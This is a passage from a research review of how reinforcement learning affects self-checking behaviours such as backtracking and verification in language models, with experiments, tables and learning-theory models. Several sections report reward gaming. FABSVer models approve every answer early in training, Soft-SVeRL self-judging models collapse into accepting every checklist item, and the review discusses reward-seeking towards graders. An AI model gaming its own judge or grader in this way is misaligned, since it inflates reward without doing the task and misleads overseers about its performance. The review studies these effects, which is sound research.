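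The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets of solutions. One contained all four behaviours, one only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other behaviour. There were also two control sets. One had no reasoning, and the other had a string of placeholder tokens as long as the reasoning in the set with all four behaviours.

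Priming Llama with the behaviours raised its final score to at least Qwen's level. After either control, Llama finished at about 30% to 35%, roughly where it had finished without priming, so extra length did not explain the gain. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which already had the behaviours but stopped exploring them. The experiments therefore provide evidence from suppressing the behaviours as well as from adding them.

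In a further test, every solution in the priming set was wrong, but Llama did as well after these examples as after correct ones. The solutions didn't need to be correct because they showed Llama how to continue after a failed attempt, and the reward later favoured the attempts that reached the target. The result may not carry over to tasks without a reliable reward.

All of these examples came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into a set rich in the four behaviours and a set with very few. They used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both sets in the same format of question, thought and answer, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama model trained on the enriched text matched Qwen, while the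 one trained on the control text improved little. This control is weaker than the one with placeholder tokens, because pages on which someone backtracks may also cover harder problems or explain them more fully, and rewriting would not remove those differences.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in whether a model improves through reinforcement learning. The priming experiments support this well for Countdown, but they don't show that verification would be enough by itself, because all five priming sets that contained the behaviours included backtracking. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown. The target is in the question, so a model only has to finish its calculation and compare two numbers, which isn't possible in most mathematics problems.

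When the priming examples had taught Llama all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet both of the weakened behaviours survived when the examples had paired them only with backtracking. Whether training keeps a behaviour therefore depends partly on what else the model can do.

Qwen's wording changed too. At first it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. A researcher counting such remarks would have concluded that verification had declined, although the model was still testing its attempts.

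### Choosing between strategies the model already has

Researchers can't easily know everything a base model can already do. For more control, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used a form of arithmetic that was probably rare in its model's pretraining data. This arithmetic has only eleven numbers, 0 to 10, and results wrap around at 11, so 7 + 10 is 6. Each problem also replaces the numbers with symbols in a new random order. In an evaluation problem, the model must find the result of applying a series of operations to a given starting number. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

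The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five operations. They trained some copies only on forward reasoning, which takes the operations in the order given, and others only on backward reasoning, which starts from the last operation and undoes each in turn. They trained a third group on both, choosing the method at random for each problem. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. A model using the less suitable method has to build an equation and solve it.

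On short problems, all three groups scored about 80% after fine-tuning. The models with one method were nearly perfect on the problems that suited it and scored between 55% and 65% on the others. The models with both methods picked one at random, so they used the wrong one half the time.

Reinforcement learning then separated the groups. This table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations:

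| Reasoning in the fine-tuning examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on short problems | After training on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

When trained on long problems, the forward-only models levelled off near 60% and the backward-only models near 50%, while the models with both methods reached at least 95% in all three runs. Reinforcement learning made the backward-only models much better at the method they already had but did not teach them the other one. Their average combines a rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems with a score that stayed at about 12% on evaluation problems.

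The models with both methods learned within about 40 steps which method suited each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. Improving at the chosen method, which they call strategy improvement, took longer and required harder problems than those in the fine-tuning examples.

The researchers saw no new strategy arise during reinforcement learning. Their classifier recognised only forward and backward reasoning, so it could have missed a third method, but a useful one would have raised accuracy above the plateaus. The fine-tuning is a more serious limitation, because training on the same 2,048 examples 20 times may have left the models unlikely to try anything else. A base model with less specialised training might explore more.

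This experiment may explain some of the rising counts of self-checking in other studies, although it didn't measure self-checking itself. When the researchers made evaluation problems 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model had simply learned to use the right method for each question, but someone tracking only that share would have seen a behaviour spread during reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may have spread in DeepSeek-R1 for the same reason. If so, the size of the increase would depend on how many of the training questions reward backtracking.

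### Planting the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues trained a model to use a word associated with self-checking, whereas Gandhi's group had trained for the practice itself. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens, more often than many released reasoning models. Before the experiment, the researchers had recorded a prediction that reinforcement learning would make the word even more common.

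After 400 training steps, the model did not write "wait" once in about 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The model may have stopped using the word only because it stopped writing the long, rambling responses that contained it. After fine-tuning, 48.4% of its responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured shorter responses, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767.

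Several results count against that explanation. The word disappeared just as completely among responses that finished within the limit. It also disappeared from a model trained on only 64 examples, which reached the limit in 18.5% of its responses. In the main control, the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The word's rate among finished responses fell from 7.45 per thousand tokens to less than 0.01, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. Some pressure towards brevity remained, because 23.3% of responses exceeded the limit at the start. But that share was still 18.6% at the end, so the model had dropped the word without becoming much better at finishing within the limit.

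The researchers also replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the same 512 solutions. Reinforcement learning removed most of these openers too, leaving about 12% of the original rate. Some of the loss of "wait" may therefore reflect a general tendency to drop an artificial habit, though "wait" disappeared more completely. With the longer limit, the model that had learned "Next," improved from 40.2% to 66.6%, nearly the same as the model that had learned "Wait,", so the planted "Wait," gave no clear advantage. The model that had learned "Next," never wrote "wait" in 8.2 million tokens at the end of training.

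### Rewarding the check as well as the answer

In all of these experiments, the reward depended on the answer. Researchers who want a model to judge its own work accurately can reward the judgement too. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first taught models a fixed routine. The model solves the problem and verifies its solution, then stops if the verdict is "correct" or tries again if it is "incorrect".

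For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers built 3,111 examples of this routine, each with up to four attempts. They took the failed attempts from the model's own responses so that it would learn to recognise its own kinds of mistakes. They fine-tuned the model on the verdicts and the final correct solution but not on the failed attempts, since it didn't need practice in writing those. They also noticed that language models tend to verify an answer by solving the problem again, so they created some examples that test the answer without a second full solution. This might catch errors that the model would repeat if it solved the problem again.

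They then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. In the outcome-level version, a response earned 1 if its last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong. In the process-level version, every attempt and every verdict earned its own 1 or −1. The process-level reward especially improved the accuracy of the intermediate steps, which the researchers think may help weaker models. The outcome-level reward gave more capable models consistent gains in reasoning.

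Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to verify its own work, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 81.6%, but most of this gain doesn't require training in self-verification. They got 80.2% by fine-tuning the same base model on an equal number of traces from another reasoning model. Kou and colleagues tested three models trained from this base with only ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored between 75.6% and 79.8%. The two studies used different prompts, so the remaining difference of a few points is not a reliable estimate of what the checks contributed.

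Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, give clearer evidence about how a model learns to judge itself. Their models write their reasoning, an answer and a verdict on that answer in a single response. If the format is right, the response earns one of four rewards:

| Answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
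| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Early in training, the models strongly tended to call all their answers correct, so their verdicts improved only because their answers did. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Later, the answers improved more slowly, and the verdicts began to improve faster than the answers because the models had started to identify some of their errors.

The reward scheme makes this early strategy sensible. If an answer has probability p of being right, approving it earns p on average, and rejecting it earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p). Approving earns more whenever p is above one third. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should therefore approve everything once it solves more than a third of the questions. It can earn more only by learning which answers have less than a one-in-three chance of being right.

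Pan and colleagues argue that slower progress on the answers forced the models to learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their curves are consistent with this, but the models may instead have been learning to do so all along, more slowly than they learned to solve problems. The early approval may also have come partly from how the researchers prepared the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, which they first fine-tuned on 5,000 correct responses, for which the right verdict is always "Correct". This can't be the whole explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter model skipped that step and behaved the same way.

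Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to teach the models to judge their own answers. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the share of verdicts that would have been correct if the FABSVer model had rejected every answer.

| Model size | Ordinary training: right answers | Ordinary training: right verdicts | FABSVer: right answers | FABSVer: right verdicts | FABSVer: rejecting everything |
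|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

After ordinary training, the models' verdicts were correct only slightly more often than their answers, as one would expect from models that approve nearly everything. The largest model's verdicts were correct even less often than before training, when 50.5% were correct. These figures come from an earlier paper, *Trust, but Verify* (2025), which used a different prompt to ask for verdicts, so the prompt may explain part of the gap.

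The FABSVer results also look less impressive against the last column. The smallest model's 79.8% is only 6.4 points above what it would score by rejecting every answer. On the AIME 2024 competition, it solved 4.6% of the problems and judged its answers correctly 91.7% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have scored 95.4%. The largest model's average margin is 17.8 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that larger models acquire more of their self-checking ability during pretraining. The growing margins fit that explanation, although the raw verdict scores fall with size.

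FABSVer trains a model to detect errors but leaves correcting them to someone else. The verdict comes after the answer, so it can't improve that answer.

### When a model's own verdict is the reward

The FABSVer models stopped approving every answer because the researchers had the right answers and could penalise a false "Correct". Many tasks have no answer key. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model's own judgement replaces the answer key.

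The task was to follow instructions. A request might ask for exactly three bullet points and a mention of Paris, and forbid the word "travel". A language model turns the request into a checklist, a judge checks whether the response satisfies each item, and the share of satisfied items becomes the reward. In the self-judging version, the same model writes the response and judges it, so training changes both how it writes and how it judges.

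Dash and colleagues started from Command R7B, a Cohere model, and measured its real progress on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check. With no safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, even though the reward it gave itself went up. The model was drifting towards answering "yes" to every item on every checklist, which the researchers call always-yes collapse.

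A small calculation shows why training leads there. Let a be the share of items that the responses satisfy, t the share of satisfied items that the judge accepts, and f the share of failed items that it accepts. The reward is then

a × t + (1 − a) × f.

With invented values of 0.7 for a, 0.9 for t and 0.3 for f, the reward is 0.72. Perfect responses would raise it to 0.90, because the judge still rejects a tenth of the good items. A judge that accepts everything would raise it to 1.00 without any improvement in the writing. When the same parameters control both writing and judging, training can raise the reward either way, and approving more responses is easier than writing better ones.

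Dash and colleagues name a second cause: a model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of responses it finds easy to write. Another of their experiments helps to separate the two causes. They used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, which had the same blind spots but couldn't become more lenient. After 200 steps the score was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. The score collapsed only when training could change the judge. The runs differ in length, so this comparison isn't exact.

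The judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. With GPT-OSS-20B as a separate, fixed judge, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps, even though that judge had accepted about 28% of the failed items in a test on the original model's responses. Its mistakes did less damage than self-judging because the model in training could not change them.

To prevent the collapse, the researchers added labelled examples that kept training the model as a judge, along with recent examples from its own output. They also took several verdicts on each item and penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The best combination reached 77.0%, a gain of about three points. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent the drift or only delay it.

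### What data supply and what rewards select

The backtracking that Gandhi's group introduced through training examples increased during reinforcement learning, while the "wait" that Kou's group introduced disappeared. The models and tasks were different, but the most likely reason for the opposite results is what the examples contained. In Countdown, dropping a failed attempt and trying another often leads to the target, so successful responses tend to include backtracking. In Kou's examples, the solutions were equally correct with "Next," or with no opener, so "wait" didn't help produce correct answers. On this reading, data can supply both a practice and its wording, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whichever parts help produce correct answers.

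However, usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning in the released OLMo-3 run made "wait" more common even where the word didn't help. Kou and colleagues leave open how much of the contrast comes from the model's earlier training and how much from the training recipe. Applying the OLMo-3 recipe to the model with the planted word would help separate the two effects.

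Researchers still disagree about whether rewards can create a strategy that the data did not supply. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. Models that had seen two-part examples learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that knew how to solve each part and had never seen them linked made no progress. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They also cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that long training on hard problems can produce new abilities.

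The disagreement matters for self-checking because a check combines several steps. The model has to recompute a value, compare it with the earlier one and decide whether to start again. A base model has seen each of these steps in ordinary text, and probably some complete corrections too. None of these experiments removed such text from pretraining. Even the control in Gandhi's web-text experiment withheld it only from 8.3 million tokens that Llama was trained on after its normal pretraining. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether reinforcement learning could produce self-checking in a model that had never seen an example of it.

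## What learning theory says about gradual and sudden change

Learning theory partly answers whether reinforcement learning can create self-checking from nothing. Even in the simplest mathematical model, the outcome depends on how often the policy already checks. In the same model, a habit can grow smoothly but seem absent at one tested checkpoint and present at a later one.

### A growth equation for a rare habit

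Suppose a policy (a language model treated as a rule for choosing what to write) checks its work with probability p, and that checking raises its expected reward by D. A single adjustable number θ, called a logit, determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is a constant plus pD, so its slope with respect to θ is D p(1 − p). Plain policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, moves θ up this slope at a learning rate h. A small change in θ in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

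dp/dt = hD p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, it grows slowly for two reasons. The model rarely produces a check during training, so there is little to reinforce, and a given change in the logit barely changes a small probability. At p = 0.6%, the base rate in one of the next section's experiments on internal states, p grows about 1,750 times more slowly than at 50%.

Integrating the equation gives the time between any two rates. The rate takes about 151 units of 1/(hD) to rise from 0.6% to 5%, another 25 to reach 50%, and another 13 to reach 90%. Someone who tested a checkpoint every 20 units would find a rate of 3% at 140, 8% at 160 and 72% at 180. These results would look like a long absence followed by a jump, although the equation and its constants stay the same throughout.

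This illustration is not fitted to any training run. It assumes that checking is equally useful on every question and at every stage, that one number controls it, and that sampling adds no noise. Other update rules give different curves. For example, a natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. This cancels one factor of p(1 − p), so the logit rises at a constant rate and dp/dt = hD p(1 − p).

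Group-normalised rewards, as in GRPO, divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If most of the variation in reward has other causes, the standard deviation stays nearly constant and normalising only changes the time scale. At the other extreme, where the check alone decides the reward, the standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), and the growth rate becomes h(p(1 − p))^1.5. The time units differ between the rows of this table, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

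| Update rule | 0.6% to 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 90% | Share of the time spent below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 151 | 25 | 13 | 80% |
| Normalised rewards, check alone decides the reward | 17.3 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 56% |
| Natural gradient | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 30% |

Under the natural gradient, the curve is an ordinary S-shape with no long period without checks. Real training could lie anywhere between these cases. Sampling noise also matters more when checks are rare. If 0.6% of answers contain a check, only about 9% of groups of 16 answers include one, and the other groups provide no evidence about whether checking helps.

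The starting rate matters most under the plain gradient, where the waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to it. A policy that starts at 6% reaches 50% in about 21 units, one that starts at 0.6% takes 176, and one that starts at 0.06% takes about 1,680. If training stopped after 200 units, the last policy would still be checking less than 0.1% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't produce checking. A policy that starts at exactly zero never changes. The effect of the starting rate may partly explain why priming helped Llama so much in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, since the examples raised the checking rate before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also stresses the starting point and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics".

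Some evidence suggests that real models change steadily beneath their visible behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how the parameters of eight language models changed under seven training algorithms. A single dominant direction of change accounted for more than 99% of the gain in reasoning performance, and the models moved along it linearly. Extrapolating from an early part of training therefore preserved over 96% of the final performance. In the natural-gradient version of the growth equation, the logit likewise rises linearly while the behaviour follows an S-curve. But the paper measured overall reasoning performance, and self-checking could have developed differently.

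### When a check is worth making

The growth equation takes D as given, but D depends on how good the checks are. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out the conditions under which finding a solution takes less computation by reflecting on failed attempts than by starting afresh each time.

In one theoretical model, a solution is a series of steps with a limited number of choices at each. When the language model's attempt fails, a reflection marks one step as wrong. The failed attempt stays in the context, and the mark makes that step less likely in later attempts. How much this narrows the search depends on where the marked step is. With 20 steps and three choices at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible solutions. Rejecting one complete attempt removes one solution, while rejecting a wrong first step removes one third of them.

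Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflections find the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas with independent attempts it can grow exponentially. If reflections find only mistakes in the second half of the solution, they may not help for a very long time. For a 40-step solution, the chance of getting the first step right would not improve during the first million or so attempts. Positive feedback can do harm, because praising a wrong step makes the model more likely to repeat it.

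These results assume that the base model gives every correct step some minimum probability and that the model never resumes from a point it has already rejected. The second assumption often fails. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models can loop back repeatedly to rejected steps, and they attribute many failed traces to these loops.

Their experiments give modest support to the rest. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to find the first mistake in arithmetic and equation-solving traces, it often chose the right step and sometimes chose a later one. In a second experiment, they cut the traces of a small DeepSeek-R1 model at various points and measured how often the model went on to solve competition problems. Among successful traces, most self-corrections changed the chance of success only slightly. Some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Because this part of the analysis excluded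 failed traces, it probably overstates the average benefit of self-correction.

If checks are useful because they locate early errors, D may stay near zero until the model can locate them. Checks would then become common only after the model had learned to direct them at those errors, however often it had checked before. The growth equation describes a different delay, in which checks are useful from the start but rare. Counting reflective words can't distinguish the two delays.

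Wolf and colleagues also connect their theory to reinforcement learning, though more loosely. They suppose that training lengthens reasoning by adding one attempt at a time, and ask how the next attempt should use the reflections so far. The best rule lowers the odds of a step each time a reflection marks it as wrong. If reflections are right 90% of the time, each mark divides the odds by nine. They say this is not a model of the full training dynamics. They also assume the model already writes reflections, so their account explains how it might come to use them but not how it starts writing them.

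### A proof that rewards can teach backtracking

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a policy to backtrack efficiently. The task is to find a path through a maze. From the start, the policy reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" (pairs of points joined by L parallel edges) that ends in a leaf. One leaf is the target, but the policy doesn't know which. It chooses each move based only on the edge it has just crossed and its direction of travel.

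Before training, the policy picks at random among the available edges. If each diamond has L parallel edges, a policy returning from a wrong leaf continues back across a diamond with probability L/(L + 1), and from there to the previous diamond with probability only 1/(L + 1). Otherwise, it turns around and heads for the wrong leaf again. With five parallel edges, the probabilities of continuing back are 5/6 and 1/6.

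Wei and Kim compare two kinds of training from this starting point. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct paths trains the policy to move forward reliably. The examples contain no dead ends, so the backward probabilities don't change, and whenever the policy starts to backtrack, it now returns straight to the wrong leaf. In their recurrence, each additional diamond multiplies the escape time by (L + 1)²/L, which is 7.2 for five edges, and they give a total search time of order W·L^K. Reinforcement learning drives all the probabilities towards 1, including the backward ones, which reduces the total to order WK.

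In an experiment with W = K = 15 and L = 5, the trained policy's expected hitting time, the average number of moves before it reached the target, settled at 4WK = 900. The policy wastes no moves inside a branch, so each branch takes 31 moves to go down and 31 to come back. But it chooses branches at random and may enter the same wrong one twice, so on average it makes 14 wrong choices before the right one. Those wrong choices take 14 × 62 = 868 moves. Reaching the fork takes one more move and going down the right branch takes 31, which brings the total to 900.

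So the policy learns to leave a dead end efficiently, which is only part of self-correction. It doesn't have to detect an error, because the only possible move at a wrong leaf is back, whereas a language model that has written 17 × 24 = 398 can continue from the mistake.

The reward is also unusual. It combines success with a length penalty, but each attempt continues until it reaches the target, so every attempt succeeds and only the length varies. The policy therefore learns to backtrack only because of the length penalty. Wei and Kim expect the same result if each attempt has a fixed limit instead, but they don't prove it.

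The proof doesn't show whether backtracking would appear gradually or suddenly. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so each logit moves at the same speed however weak the training signal is. This removes the slow start in the growth equation. The experiment did show a different delay, because the backward probabilities in the middle of the branches fell slightly at first. A policy facing backwards there may be leaving a dead end, or it may have turned round by accident on the way to the target. Once it stops turning round by accident, continuing back becomes the better choice.

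Imitation can also teach backtracking if the examples contain it. Wei and Kim prove that the original policy, when fine-tuned on traces from the reinforcement-learned policy, achieves the same order of search time as that policy. This agrees with the word counts for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Wei and Kim also show that much of the gap between the reinforcement-learned policy and the one fine-tuned on shortest paths disappears if an external program prevents crossing the same edge twice in the same direction. The shortest-path policy then needs time of order WKL, which differs from the reinforcement-learned policy's time by only a factor of L.

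### Why the data matter

When a task has no dead ends, training with rewards can remove a model's backward steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that receives two separate chains of points and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain, and the reward depends only on this final answer. At each step, the model can move forward, backward or to the other chain.

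The reward does not penalise detours, so a model that mostly steps backward can still earn nearly the full reward if it stays on the right chain and eventually reaches the end. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct route if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The time required grows with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

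A wandering model usually loses its way on a long chain. After jumping between distant points, it is equally likely to finish at either end. It therefore earns the reward half the time by luck, and the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. On a short problem, one or two forward steps reach the right answer before the model loses its way.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer and a simplified form of attention, training adjusts only part of the model, and the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward. The researchers relaxed most of these assumptions in small experiments and saw the same pattern. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, while training on an even mixture of complexities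 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Even a mixture that stopped at complexity 10 gave 91.6%.

These results are good evidence that easy examples help, but weaker evidence for the mechanism in the proof, because a model that solves half of its hard arithmetic problems probably gets most of its rewards on them by reasoning, not by luck.

### Why the proof and the experiments disagree about new strategies

Wei and Kim's policy learns to backtrack, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* never learned the reasoning method missing from their fine-tuning examples. The two results are compatible because the policy and the models began training from different starting points.

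In the maze, single backward moves are common from the beginning, but a long unbroken series of them is rare. With 15 diamonds and five edges, an untrained policy would back all the way out of a branch without turning round about once in seven trillion tries. Someone who looked for complete retreats in its output would conclude that the behaviour was absent before training and new afterwards. But reinforcement learning only has to make each backward move more likely, and each improvement shortens the search a little and so earns more reward immediately.

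After fine-tuning on only one method, the models in *Select and Improve* probably rarely sampled even the first steps of the other. Completing only half of the other method would also have earned no reward, since the reward depended on the final answer. The models' outputs also had a length limit, while the maze policy could keep moving until it succeeded.

According to the theory, therefore, the behaviors that make up self-checking matter at least as much as the complete habit. If a base model already recomputes values, compares numbers and restarts sentences, and each of these helps a little by itself, reinforcement learning could combine them into a habit that the base model almost never showed. If they help only in combination, the model has to combine them by chance before training can reinforce the result. Neither case covers a model that lacks these behaviors.

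### Grokking, and plateaus between levels of difficulty

Sudden improvement has a longer history in other kinds of training. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks learning arithmetic tables could memorise their training examples, do poorly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. Nanda and colleagues later examined the inside of such a network and found that the mechanism behind the general solution had been forming gradually before the jump.

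Pretraining also has abrupt transitions. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2022. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia are of this kind. The later work finds gradual preparation behind some of these jumps and an element of chance in their timing, but it doesn't dismiss them as measurement errors.

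*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains how similar plateaus can arise in reinforcement learning. The paper's model starts in one state, applies a list of n moves in order and outputs the final state. It can already apply any single move, so it only has to learn through reinforcement learning which move to look up next. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise.

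Let Δ be roughly the probability of getting one step right. On a problem with n steps, the model then earns the reward with a probability of about Δⁿ, and the training signal from problems of that length is proportional to Δⁿ(1 − Δ). This table shows the signal for three lengths, using the same Δ for each, although in the full theory Δ is lower on longer problems.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
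|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, the model learns only from the short problems. As this learning raises Δ, the signal from the 15-step problems grows, and later so does the signal from the 45-step problems. If the lengths are close together, each length starts to contribute before the signal from the previous one has faded, which Huang and colleagues call a relay. If the lengths are far apart, the model has almost solved the short problems, and their signal has nearly gone, before the long ones contribute anything. The reward on long problems then stays near zero for a long time before rising abruptly.

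The all-or-nothing rule delays the learning itself here because it sets the reward as well as the score. Δ still rises during the plateau, so measuring single steps would reveal the progress. In the smooth case, performance at each length also rises quickly once its reward becomes visible, but overall progress is steady because the rises follow one another closely.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training two Qwen models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. The researchers then mixed the lengths. When the gaps between lengths were small, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the one before it. When the gaps were large, accuracy on the next length showed a long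 plateau, and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

For the smaller model, one mixture included every length from three to nine digits and the other only three, six and nine, so the hardest problems were the same in both. For the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the hardest length rose from 10 to 18 digits along with the gap between lengths, which makes the effect of the gap harder to isolate. The tests counted only exactly correct products and always used the model's most probable next token, and both choices make a jump in measured accuracy sharper.

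The paper compares these plateaus to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This is only an analogy, because the theory is about when a model becomes accurate on longer problems, and the model it studies can't go back and correct a step. Huang and colleagues say they can't yet analyse search and planning. A gap in difficulty could still produce a sudden rise in checking if checking starts to help only on problems of a certain length.

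Another theory predicts jumps for a different reason. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), training should move from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well. In a small grid world, performance did improve in sharp steps, and a measure of the policy's complexity rose with each one. An agent in a grid world differs greatly from a pretrained language model, which already has many complex behaviours when reinforcement learning begins.

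### Why traits spread, including useless ones

Released models learn from many kinds of task at once, and their training can also spread habits that don't themselves increase reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. A trait becomes more common if responses that show it tend to receive more reward than others, even if the trait did not contribute to that reward.

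The paper demonstrates this with an artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the actions, and a trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. Training with GRPO increased the trait when it was positively correlated with reward and reduced it when the correlation was negative. This could explain why "wait" became so common in the released OLMo-3 run even where it didn't help. If longer, more careful responses used "wait" more often and also earned more reward, training would have made the word more common along with those responses. Nobody has measured the covariance between "wait" and reward in the OLMo-3 run.

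Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers' main concern is reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever its grader rewards instead of the intended task.

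The growth equation roughly explains why task variety should matter. Suppose training divides its time equally among m kinds of task. A general habit that works on all of them gets m times as much reinforcement as a trick that works on only one. Since the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/p, a general habit that starts 100 times rarer than each trick still overtakes them if there are more than about 100 kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of reward-seeking, finds a comparable trade-off, in which a general strategy that is rarer at the start needs more diverse training to dominate. The boundary is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

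Self-checking could benefit in the same way, since recomputing a result is useful in mathematics, programming and many other tasks. But it would benefit only to the extent that the same habit of checking works across these tasks, and the results of *To Mix or To Merge* suggest that at least some of the skill is specific to a subject.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in OLMo-3 and did not find it. This single result doesn't refute the prediction about variety, because the study compares models before and after reinforcement learning, not models with narrow and varied training. A direct test for self-checking would train copies of one base model with the same compute, some on one kind of task and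 others on many, and measure how often each copy checks its work on tasks that none of them has seen.

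## What internal measurements show

According to the theory, reinforcement learning can build a habit of self-checking from parts that the base model already has. A model may compute something useful without writing it down, so researchers look for those parts in its hidden states as well as its text. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each list has 1,536 numbers.

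### Probing and steering

A probe predicts some property from a hidden state. The usual kind gives each number in the state h a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, such as states from right and wrong solutions, and test it on new ones. If it succeeds, the states contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered properties that the models did not need for their task.

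Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model writes, researchers add a vector v to its hidden state, with a number λ setting the strength:

h′ = h + λv.

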